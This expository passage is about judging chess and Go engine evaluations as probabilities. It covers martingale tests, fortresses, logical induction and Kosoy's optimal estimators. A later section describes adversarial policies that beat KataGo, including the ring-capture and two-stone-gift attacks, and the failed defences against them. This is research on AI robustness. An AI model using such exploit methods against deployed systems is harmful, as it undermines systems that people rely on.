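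This comparison would be legitimate if the scores were calibrated probabilities. A probability of 0.9 means the same confidence after a short search as after a long one, although further search is more likely to change the short search's estimate. Pawn scores from different depths are also comparable if a given score stands for the same probability at every depth. Crafty's scores may not have met this condition, but we can't tell that from one position that we already know to be won.

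### Testing for predictable changes

A test of the martingale property needs only two probabilities for each position, one from early in the analysis and one from later. Unlike the calibration tests in the earlier sections, it doesn't require true values or game results, so it could cover the middlegame positions that no tablebase includes.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, devised a test of this kind for language models, the programs behind chatbots. They fit a straight line to many cases:

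change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief.

The martingale property requires both coefficients to be zero, apart from chance variation. The score is the slope, β₁. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, while a negative slope means that beliefs tend to move towards the middle. He et al. had a second model read each model's reasoning and rate the belief expressed at the start and end, using questions about future events, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper. They found widespread positive slopes in models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4. Where they could check the answers, a larger slope was associated with a worse Brier score.

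The slope alone can miss a drift: if every probability rises by 0.05, the slope is zero and only β₀ shows the change. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models people who don't fully trust their source of evidence, and proves that their beliefs can violate the martingale property in only three ways: beliefs drift towards one particular answer, extreme beliefs become more extreme, or extreme beliefs become more moderate. An engine could show the first kind of violation if its search favours the side that makes the last choice at the bottom of the tree, as the bias from picking the highest estimate would suggest.

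Measurement errors can also produce a false result. If the first reading of a belief happens to be too high, the next will usually be lower, even if the belief hasn't changed. Suppose beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The slope will then be −0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2 for a perfect reasoner. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this by using a still earlier reading, which reflects the same belief but has a different error. A test of an engine's displayed probability should leave out this correction, because that probability is read directly rather than inferred from a text. If it jumps up at one depth and usually falls back at the next, the predictable fall reflects an error in the engine's estimates.

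The 2026 study applies a second test, developed by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which compares a belief's movement with the reduction in its uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the belief p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. For a martingale, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. In the step from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, the movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and the uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is also 0.09. If an engine's score switches between 0.5 and 0.6 ten times, its movement is 0.10, but its uncertainty is still 0.25. One such case could be chance, but if it is typical, the engine is overreacting to what it finds.

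Nobody seems to have applied either test to a chess engine. Someone who did would have to choose the positions without looking at the deeper scores. A positive slope would show that the early probabilities were too cautious, and a negative one that they were too confident. Passing would prove much less, because an engine whose scores never changed with depth would pass even if it displayed 50% for every position or gave a drawn position a 99% chance of being a win.

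### Fortresses

Engines have come close to that last failure in *fortresses*, drawn positions where one side is far ahead in material but cannot make progress. Guid and Bratko take an example from an endgame manual by Mark Dvoretsky. White can capture Black's queen with a knight, and every leading engine of the time did so. Black recaptures and soon has a bishop against a queen, but White's pieces cannot get through the pawns. The correct plan was to leave the queen alone and manoeuvre slowly to win a pawn.

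Once the fortress was in place, Rybka gave the defender a score between −6.80 and −6.74 at every depth from 2 to 20. A fortress holds the draw, so that score is badly wrong as an estimate of the true value. But scores of winning positions usually grow with depth, and this one varied by only 0.06 of a pawn. Guid and Bratko suggest using the lack of growth to detect fortresses. A second sign is that several different moves get almost the same score, because none of them makes progress. In another of Dvoretsky's fortresses, the scores of Rybka's top five moves were practically identical from depth 9 onwards.

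The test of this idea used two engines, Rybka and Houdini, on twelve fortresses from the manual. In all twelve, both engines' scores stayed practically the same from some depth on, apart from slight oscillations in Houdini's.

The sequence of scores thus carries information that the last score does not. Suppose that 2% of positions scored near 6.8 are fortresses, that 95% of fortresses have flat scores, and that 5% of true wins do too. Among 1,000 such positions, 19 fortresses and 49 wins will have flat scores. A player who sees a flat sequence should therefore lower her probability of a win from 98% to 49/68, or about 72%, even though the score hasn't changed, because the score usually grows in a true win. If the score does grow, she should raise her probability to about 99.9%. The average over both cases, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 98%, as the martingale property requires.

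The percentages in this example are invented, and the experiment doesn't provide real ones. Guid and Bratko looked only at known fortresses, so they did not measure how often scores stay flat in won positions. This does happen, since Rybka's score stayed flat with king and rook against king. A flat score is a reason to doubt that a position is won, but the strength of that evidence depends on the engine.

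A score that rises with depth can also reveal the way out of an apparent fortress. In a third position from the manual, White can win only by sacrificing two of the three remaining pawns. On normal settings, Rybka did not choose the first sacrifice even at depth 30. Guid and Bratko then made it calculate an exact score for every legal move. The sacrifice started well below the other moves, but its score kept rising while theirs stayed flat, and it ranked first at depth 17. Scoring every move takes much longer than a normal search, so they recommend the method mainly for correspondence chess, where players have days for each move.

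Guid and Bratko repeated the fortress experiment with Stockfish 8 in 2017 and still described detecting fortresses as an unsolved problem. Guid's thesis had said that Monte Carlo tree search could already detect them, but two years after the thesis, he and Bratko called this possible but unproven. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of AlphaZero, includes fortresses in a set of positions that are difficult for engines. In one of these positions, White can reach a type of fortress that human players know, but the extra material on the board makes it hard to visualize.

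Current versions of Stockfish handle fortresses partly through the fifty-move rule. The engine reduces its static evaluation as moves pass without a capture or pawn move, so in a completely blocked position the score falls towards zero as the search deepens. It falls slowly because a search of 20 single moves covers only a fifth of the 100 that the rule allows, and because the attacker can restart the count with a harmless pawn move or an exchange. In these versions, a large advantage that shrinks steadily with depth is therefore a warning sign of a fortress, as a flat score was in Rybka.

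## Logical induction as a standard for engine scores

A bookmaker who knows nothing about chess can make money from a player whose probabilities drift in a predictable direction. We can test forecasts in general the same way, by letting a gambler bet against them however he likes and seeing whether he gets rich.

### Testing forecasts by betting

Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, describe the test as a game. Before each event, a forecaster announces a probability pᵢ that it will happen. A gambler then buys hᵢ tickets at £pᵢ each, or sells them if hᵢ is negative. Each ticket pays £1 if the event happens. If xᵢ is 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the gambler's capital becomes

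Kᵢ = Kᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ).

The gambler starts with £1 and may never make a bet that could put him in debt. If the forecasts are the true chances of the events, every bet is fair, and the probability that his capital ever reaches £c is at most 1/c. A gambler who turns £1 into £1,000 has therefore either been extremely lucky or found a fault in the forecasts.

Miscalibration is one such fault. Suppose White wins only 60% of the positions in which an engine gives it a 70% chance of winning. In each position, the gambler sells enough tickets that he loses a seventh of his capital if White wins and gains a third if White doesn't. Over ten positions with six wins, his capital grows by a factor of (6/7)⁶ × (4/3)⁴, or about 1.25. At that rate it passes £1,000 after a little over 300 positions.

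The gambler may also choose to bet only on positions of a certain type, such as rook endings, so forecasts that are calibrated overall can still fail the test. The test uses only the forecasts and the results, so how the engine works doesn't matter. In 1985 Dawid proposed accepting a series of forecasts only if no computable betting strategy of this kind made unlimited gains against them.

This standard is too strict for forecasts of true values. A program with enough time can work out the true value of any chess position, so a computable gambler could always bet correctly. Settling the bets is also a problem, because nobody learns the true value of a middlegame position soon after the bet.

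### Shares in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues deal with both problems in their theory of logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one answer to the question of how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The theory treats sentences as shares in a market:

- *Prices*: On each day n, the reasoner gives every sentence in a formal language a price between 0 and 1. A share in "White wins position 12" pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 60 cents stands for a probability of 0.6.
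- *Theorems*: A slow process publishes a finite set of theorems and adds to it over time. On day n, for example, the set might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
- *Traders*: A trader is an algorithm that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares at the current prices. It must write down its strategy for day n in *polynomial time*, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The size of its orders must vary continuously with the prices.
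- *Net worth*: A trader's net worth is its cash plus the value of its shares. While the truth of a sentence is open, this value is uncertain, so the theory calculates it for every assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems have not yet ruled out by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not".

A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible net worth, over all days and all remaining assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices. A *logical inductor* is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

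Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears, every share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day from then on. The most it could ever have lost is what it spent before the proof appeared. A trader that keeps winning only by risking ever larger sums does not count, because its net worth has no lower limit.

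Traders can also profit without a proof. If "White wins position 12" costs 30 cents and "White does not win position 12" costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents, and the pair is worth $1 under every assignment. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if a market paid out only on proof, its prices would reflect provability. Valuing shares by assignments instead pushes the prices of a sentence and its negation towards a total of $1, even if neither is ever proved.

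In the Dutch book argument for logical omniscience, the bookmaker can use any logical fact, whereas a trader in logical induction has to find such facts in polynomial time and be able to profit from them without limit.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer give a simple way to defeat a single gambler who bets on one event at a time. The forecaster first looks at the gambler's strategy, a continuous function S(p) for how many tickets he will buy at each price p.

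- If S(p) = 0 at some price, the forecaster announces that price, and the gambler doesn't bet.
- If S(p) is always positive, the forecaster announces 1, and the gambler pays £1 for tickets that can't pay more than £1.
- If S(p) is always negative, the forecaster announces 0, and the gambler gives tickets away for nothing.

For example, a gambler with S(p) = 3 − 10p buys below 0.3 and sells above it, so the forecaster announces 0.3. The gambler's capital never grows. The survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) uses the same approach to derive simple algorithms for calibrated forecasts.

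The method fails if the gambler's strategy can jump from buying to selling. Dawid imagined an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. A gambler who buys at every price below 0.5 and sells at every other price wins each time, because there is no price at which he doesn't trade. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must have such a price in between, and the forecaster can safely choose it.

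A logical inductor faces infinitely many sentences and traders. On day n, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues takes three steps:

1. It gives each trader a budget, and scales down any orders that could take the trader's losses beyond that budget.
2. It combines the first n traders on a list of all polynomial-time traders into a single *trading firm*. Trader number k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so the traders can't lose more than $2 between them. If any trader on the list exploits the prices, the firm does too, because the others' losses can't cancel unlimited gains.
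3. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders gain at most 2^(−n) dollars under any assignment.

Such prices always exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, under which every continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Here each sentence's price is one coordinate of a point in a many-dimensional cube. The firm's total gains stay below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so the firm does not exploit the prices, and neither does any trader on the list.

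The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation because it tries one set of prices after another and checks each against every relevant assignment. With 100 sentences there can be 2^100 assignments, or about 10^30. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They also prove that no computable formula can give, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays close to 1. Such a formula could be used to decide which sentences have proofs, and no algorithm can do that.

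Other approaches have worse problems with computability. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that various natural ways of assigning probabilities to statements of arithmetic produce numbers that no algorithm can compute. An algorithm can at least compute the probabilities that a logical inductor assigns on any given day.

### What the criterion guarantees

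In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list twelve requirements for good reasoning about unproved statements. They designed the logical induction criterion to meet only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient betting strategies. The other ten, including calibration, follow from the criterion.

Most of the theorems concern an *efficient list*, an infinite sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … for which an algorithm can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. Pₙ(φₙ) is the price of the nth sentence on day n. The theorems assume that the axioms are consistent and that the published theorems eventually settle everything the axioms settle.

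- *Convergence*: The price of every sentence approaches a limit. The limits obey the axioms of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute.
- *Early belief*: If every sentence in an efficient list is a theorem, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. If the axioms refute every sentence in the list, it approaches 0.
- *Pseudorandom frequencies*: Suppose the axioms settle every sentence in an efficient list, and the proportion of true sentences approaches p in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make, even a rule that uses the prices. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p.
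- *Calibration*: Suppose the axioms settle every sentence in an efficient list, and Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b infinitely often. If the proportion of true sentences among these cases settles down, it settles on a value from a to b. If it never settles down, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value in that range infinitely often.
- *Unbiasedness*: Take the same kind of list and any selection an efficient rule can make. The average difference between the price and the truth (1 or 0) comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it settles down, it settles on 0. It always settles down if the selected sentences come up on days that an efficient rule fixes in advance, and a computer can settle each one in a time proportional to the number of the day on which the next one comes up.

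In the exact statements, a selection gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1. The weights vary continuously with the prices and add up to infinity.

The proofs describe traders that would exploit any prices without these properties. If a price did not converge, it would keep crossing some gap, say from below 0.4 to above 0.6. A trader could repeatedly buy one share below 0.4 and sell it above 0.6, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

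Early belief is the most surprising of these properties, because the proof of φₙ may appear long after day n. But if the prices of the theorems on the list kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy one share, wait for the theorem's proof, make at least 10 cents and start again. Its gains would be unlimited, however slowly the proofs arrived.

The condition about settling down matters for calibration. A list of sentences could come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, with each block either all true or all false depending on a digit of π that nobody can predict. The right price for each sentence is 0.5. But just after a block of a million true sentences, at least 90% of the list so far is true, so the prices look badly miscalibrated. A list of chess positions would have the same problem if it contained longer and longer runs of positions from games with the same true value.

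Logical inductors also have an approximate form of the martingale property. For an efficient list, as n grows, Pₙ(φₙ) approaches the market's expected price, on day n, for φₙ on a chosen later day.

### Chess on ever larger boards

Most of these theorems are about infinite lists, but the standard board has only finitely many positions, so an infinite list needs larger boards. *Playing Games with Algorithms* describes the version of chess that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein studied, in which each side has one king and the numbers of other pieces grow with the board. Suppose a program quickly sets up one position on each board, with position k on a k × k board, and let φₖ be the statement that White wins position k under perfect play. There is no fifty-move rule, and a game that never ends is a draw.

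A brute-force search can settle any of these positions, as *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) points out, so each φₖ is either provable or refutable. But a k × k board allows up to 13^(k²) arrangements, because each square is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. That is about 10^71 for the standard board and more than 10^445 for a 20 × 20 board. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's result rules out any method that solves all positions in time polynomial in k, though the positions on a particular list could be easier.

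The list must move to larger boards quickly. If it went through every position on each board before moving on, the day number would soon be so large that a polynomial-time trader could solve each position by backward induction on the day it came up. The prices would then have to approach the true values.

With one position per board, the criterion doesn't require prices to match the true values, but it does require more than calibration. Suppose White wins 80% of the positions in which White is a rook ahead and 30% of the rest, and no efficient rule can improve on these figures. A more general version of the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies implies that prices must approach 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. If the two groups are equally common, a constant price of 0.55 would be calibrated, but a trader could profit by buying shares in the first group and selling in the second.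 The criterion therefore requires as much resolution as efficient rules can provide.

The prices of linked positions must also be consistent. If an efficient rule picks one of White's moves in every position, the price of φₖ can't keep falling short of the price of "White wins after this move" by more than a fixed amount, however small. Minimax and the product rule both guarantee this within a single search tree.

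### A trader that sells drawn positions

Suppose infinitely many positions on the list contain a wall of pawns that spans the board. A white pawn and a black pawn face each other on every file, and the pairs zigzag up and down by one row, so no pawn can move or capture another. Each king stands behind its own pawns. White also has several rooks, but they can't get past White's own pawns. Black has only a king and pawns, and can move the king back and forth. Every position of this kind is a fortress and therefore a draw.

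Now suppose an engine that can play on boards of any size always gives White at least a 20% chance of a win in these positions. A trader can exploit its prices as follows:

1. When a position with a pawn wall comes up, sell one share in "White wins position k" for at least 20 cents.
2. Wait until the published theorems refute the sentence, which makes the share worthless.
3. Keep the money and repeat with the next position of this kind.

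While a sale is open, the worst outcome is that White wins and the trader has to pay out $1, for a net loss of at most 80 cents. Each completed sale adds at least 20 cents. The trader's net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the engine violates the criterion.

The trader also has to obey the rules on continuity and time. It can meet the first by selling nothing at 10 cents, a full share at 20 cents, and a fraction in between that rises steadily with the price. It can meet the second by checking the published theorems for a limited time each day, so it may notice a refutation late but never acts on one that doesn't exist.

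The profits could take an extremely long time to arrive. If the theorems settled position k only on day 2^k, a sale on day 10 would close on day 1,024, and a sale on day 1,024 would close on day 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. A short general proof that pawn walls hold would make the profits arrive far sooner. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose the traders in their proofs for simplicity, and that cleverer ones could profit faster. The delay does not affect whether the engine meets the criterion.

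### Where the comparison with engines breaks down

No finite record can show that an engine violates the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that anyone can change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, however badly, and it will still be a logical inductor. An engine could overprice the first billion pawn walls and still satisfy the criterion if it priced all later ones correctly.

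On the standard board, the criterion requires only that the probability assigned to each position eventually approach its true value. A program could give every position a 50% chance until it had solved chess by backward induction, then switch to the exact values. It would satisfy the criterion just as well as a program whose probabilities had been excellent all along.

On larger boards, no engine whose thinking time is polynomial in the size of the board can meet the criterion. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's proof gives an efficient way to turn any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer in exponential time into a chess position that White wins exactly when the answer is yes. The question can be about the engine itself, so a standard technique for writing programs that refer to themselves can be used to construct a position that White wins exactly when the engine gives White less than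 a 50% chance. A trader with a little more time than the engine can run it, see the price and bet on the right side, gaining at least 50 cents on each such position. A logical inductor avoids this loss because its calculations take too long for any polynomial-time trader to repeat. Its prices for sentences that refer to them in this way approach 0.5 so closely that traders can't tell which side of 0.5 they will fall on.

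Nobody will meet such positions in a real game. Giving the traders less time than the engine would avoid the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their method also works with weaker traders, such as those that run in linear time, although the prices then have fewer good properties.

A logical inductor learns from theorems, while AlphaZero and Leela learn from the results of self-play. "White wins position k" and "this engine, playing White against itself, wins from position k" are different sentences and can have different prices. Garrabrant and colleagues' framework allows sources of facts other than proofs, so the daily announcements could include game results, and a logical inductor could learn to price both kinds of sentence. An engine that prices the first from the frequency of the second will misprice it wherever the engine regularly misses wins in self-play. If an efficient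 rule could recognize those positions, a trader using it would profit once the proofs appeared.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes a logical inductor as giving more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, and contrasts this with estimates that rest on arguments about the particular statement. An engine does some of each, since its network reflects past results and its search examines the position on the board.

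### Which errors count as failures

Someone who accepts all these objections can still use the criterion to decide which errors count as failures. An engine fails if an efficient rule can keep finding positions that it prices too high, or keep finding positions that it prices too low. Giving White a 60% chance in a drawn position is not necessarily a failure, and overlooking a win that takes hundreds of moves is not a failure in itself. Always overpricing an easily recognized kind of fortress is a failure. So is giving different prices to positions that must have the same value, which lets a trader profit without knowing who is winning.

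In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for such contradictions in Leela's values, which run from −1 to +1. Leela made 400 passes of search for each position. The table shows how often its values for two related positions differed by more than a given amount.

| Related positions | Number tested | Difference above 0.1 | Difference above 0.5 |
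|---|---|---|---|
| Board without pawns, rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Before and after Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Colours exchanged | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

If a share pays $1 for a win and 50 cents for a draw, a difference of 0.5 on Leela's scale is worth 25 cents. A trader who bought the cheaper version of a position and sold the more expensive one would be certain to gain at least that much. Leela's scores allowed such a profit in about 180 of the 200,000 positions without pawns. However, these positions were artificial, and Fluri and colleagues recorded the largest difference they found among several versions of each. Positions from real games with the colours exchanged produced far fewer contradictions.

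The changes after a recommended move are weaker evidence of a fault, because the second search starts one move later and can go deeper. But some of the changes were drastic. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then lowered the chance to 0% after Black played it.

Searching eight times as long reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. On boards without pawns, Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many contradictions when they used an algorithm to look for them instead of sampling positions at random. A trader would also look for contradictions, so it could win more than the rates in random samples suggest.

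## What can be asked of a reasoner with limited time

A chess engine may have only a few minutes to score a position, whereas a logical inductor has unlimited time and only has to be right eventually. It is fairer to compare the engine with other programs that have about as much time, and to fault it only for errors that one of them could have predicted.

### The best estimate in polynomial time

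Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) turns this idea into a definition. In its opening example, a car passes with the licence plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of ten to one that the number is not prime. As with 1,000,003, checking that the number is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 raises the chance that it is prime, in this case from about 6% to about 24% (Kosoy rounds it to 22%). Taking the bet is therefore sensible, even though it loses because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

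Kosoy distinguishes such questions from open conjectures, which may never be settled. We know in advance how long it would take to test the number. We also know how long it would take to solve a chess position, although that time is impractically long.

The definition applies to a whole class of yes-or-no questions, together with a rule for how often each one comes up. For chess, we could draw a random position on a k × k board for each k and ask whether White can force a win. Let f(x) be 1 if White can do so in position x, and 0 otherwise. A program P that runs in time polynomial in k is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every other such program Q,

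average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) is a margin that shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other fixed power of 1/k. In other words, no rival has a noticeably better Brier score on large boards.

If P is optimal, no efficient rule can predict its errors either. Let S(x) be a number that a polynomial-time program can compute from the position, such as 1 for rook endings and 0 for everything else. Then the average of (P(x) − f(x)) × S(x) must be close to 0. If it were a number c further from 0, another efficient program could subtract a suitable multiple of S from P's estimates and improve the Brier score by c² divided by the average of S².

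Suppose 10% of positions are of an easily recognized kind, and P gives each of them a 0.9 probability of being a win when only half are wins. Then c is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and the average of S² is 0.1. A rival that lowers these estimates by 0.4 and copies the rest improves the Brier score by 0.04² / 0.1 = 0.016.

Kosoy proves that optimal estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under mild conditions they are calibrated. Their values add for mutually exclusive events and multiply for independent events, where "independent" means that no efficient program can use one event to predict the other.

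They are also unique, in that any two optimal estimators for the same class of questions give nearly the same answers on average. This partly solves the frequentist's problem of choosing a reference class, because once we fix how positions are drawn and how much time the estimator has, we don't need to decide which features count. But drawing positions differently can change the probabilities.

Proving that an optimal estimator exists is harder. Kosoy has two general theorems, both for a particular choice of the margin ε. The first covers every class of questions, but the estimator needs a short hint for each board size, and finding the hint may take an extremely large amount of computation.

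The second theorem applies if a program can efficiently generate random questions with answers that are correct on average. A learner can then try every program up to a certain length on a large sample, stop each after a fixed time, and keep the one with the smallest squared error.

AlphaZero's training resembles this method. Self-play supplies positions with results, and training adjusts a network to reduce its squared error on them, though it does not try every possible network. But self-play results are biased estimates of the true values, so even a perfect learner would end up with the best forecast of self-play results rather than the true values. Nobody knows an efficient way to generate ordinary middlegame positions with unbiased estimates of their results under perfect play.

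Some questions have no optimal estimator. Suppose there is only one position for each board size, such as a version of the starting position. For any given size, a program needs only one extra bit to store the right answer. Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator would have to do about as well as programs given that bit, so it would have to be almost exactly right. If no efficient program can be that accurate, there is no optimal estimator. The theory therefore has no standard for judging a belief that the starting position of chess is a draw, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence.

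The definition is trivial on the standard board, because a large enough table could store every answer. It is still a useful guide if we replace "polynomial time" with a specific time limit and compare an engine with programs that could run within that limit.

### Errors that an onlooker can predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* describes a similar standard for comparing one reasoner with another. An agent is *epistemically efficient* relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. His example is the price of a heavily traded share. The price may be wrong and may fall sharply next month, but anyone who claims to predict such falls reliably is probably mistaken.

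An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you cannot find a better way to achieve its goals. Yudkowsky illustrates this with chess programs. An ordinary player who thinks she has found a better move than the one a modern engine chose should conclude that she has overlooked something.

An engine can meet the second standard without meeting the first. A club player who recognizes one of Dvoretsky's fortresses can predict that Rybka's score of −6.80 for the defender is far too low, even if she would lose every game against Rybka.

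Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would correct such a bias, since it could use any reasoning that revealed the bias to us. Rybka could not do this because it did not check its own errors for patterns, and neither does a neural network with fixed weights.

### A blind spot in Go

The most thorough search for predictable errors in a game engine comes from Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses a network and tree search much like AlphaZero's.

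Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not see the network's weights. An early version won by tricking KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game. After the researchers blocked this trick, the adversary learned a better one. It lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring.

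The table gives results against KataGo without the block. The adversary used 600 passes of search per move.

| KataGo's passes of search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 passes, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary, which was trained with about 14% as much computing power as KataGo, loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's method from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. It worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones.

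For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

KataGo's confidence may have been justified early in these games. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that KataGo was probably ahead, and a human in its place could have gone on to win. But according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo remains confident many moves after it has irreversibly lost. By then, an estimate of 99% is far from both the true value and the result, with a squared error of 0.98, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of 50%.

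### How a calibrated engine can be reliably wrong

All of this can be true even if KataGo is well calibrated on ordinary games. Suppose one in 10,000 of the positions it scores at 99% contains a doomed ring, and it wins 99% of the others. It then wins 0.99 × 0.9999, or 98.99%, overall. A test would need about four million independent positions to detect the difference from 99%. The rings add only about 0.0001 to the Brier score.

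A calibration test samples positions in their usual proportions. The adversary changes those proportions by steering the game, so a class that normally makes up one position in 10,000 comes up in nearly every game. As with the tic-tac-toe program, the network's values are unreliable for positions that were rare in its training.

The standards in this section and the previous one differ on this error. A logical inductor can't keep making it as long as rings keep appearing, however rarely, because a trader could bet only on those positions.

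Whether an optimal polynomial-time estimator can misjudge the rings depends on how common they are. If they made up one position in 10,000 on boards of every size, correcting the error would improve the Brier score by about 0.0001. That improvement would eventually exceed the shrinking margin ε(k), so the definition rules out the error. But if the rings' share of positions shrank faster than any power of 1/k as the board grew, an optimal estimator could misjudge all of them.

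KataGo is also not epistemically efficient relative to an amateur who knows the trick. But KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. An error can therefore be hard to discover even if it is very easy to predict once someone has found the rule. Kosoy's definition counts only the time that a rival program takes to run, not the effort of finding that program.

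### Attempts to repair the error

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo when KataGo used 32 passes of search per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began winning again by using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other used a different type of network.

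KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network determined whether groups were safe by a local method that failed on larger groups. Each layer of such a network combines information only from nearby points. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

New adversaries beat all of these programs. The first row of the table comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

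| Defence | New attack | Defender's passes per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rings, May 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on rings, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on rings, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Smaller inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
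| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot make the recapture it needs because of the rule against repeating a position. The other attacks all use rings. People see only minor differences between these attacks and can defend against each about as easily, but what the networks learned about one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to the next.

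The transformer result shows that convolutional layers are not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that shares the program's misjudgments does little to make it explore positions where those misjudgments matter.

The defences did make some attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the program from the nine-round defence when that program used 512 passes, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Much more training of this kind might make new attacks require too much computing power to find, although the engine would still have predictable errors.

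### Estimates that respond to arguments

A person can learn to avoid the ring attack from a single explanation, while KataGo needed many games. Neither calibration nor Kosoy's definition requires an estimate to change when someone supplies a good argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a standard that does. It defines a *heuristic estimator* as an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, even without a complete proof.

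Their central principle, the *presumption of independence*, is that the estimator should multiply the probabilities of two events if no argument connects them. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About one in ln x of the numbers near x is prime. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln x)². Summing this over the numbers up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs.

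The reasoner can then correct the estimate by argument. If x is a prime greater than 2, x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar arguments about divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lower the chance somewhat. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 8,250. The actual number of pairs is 8,169.

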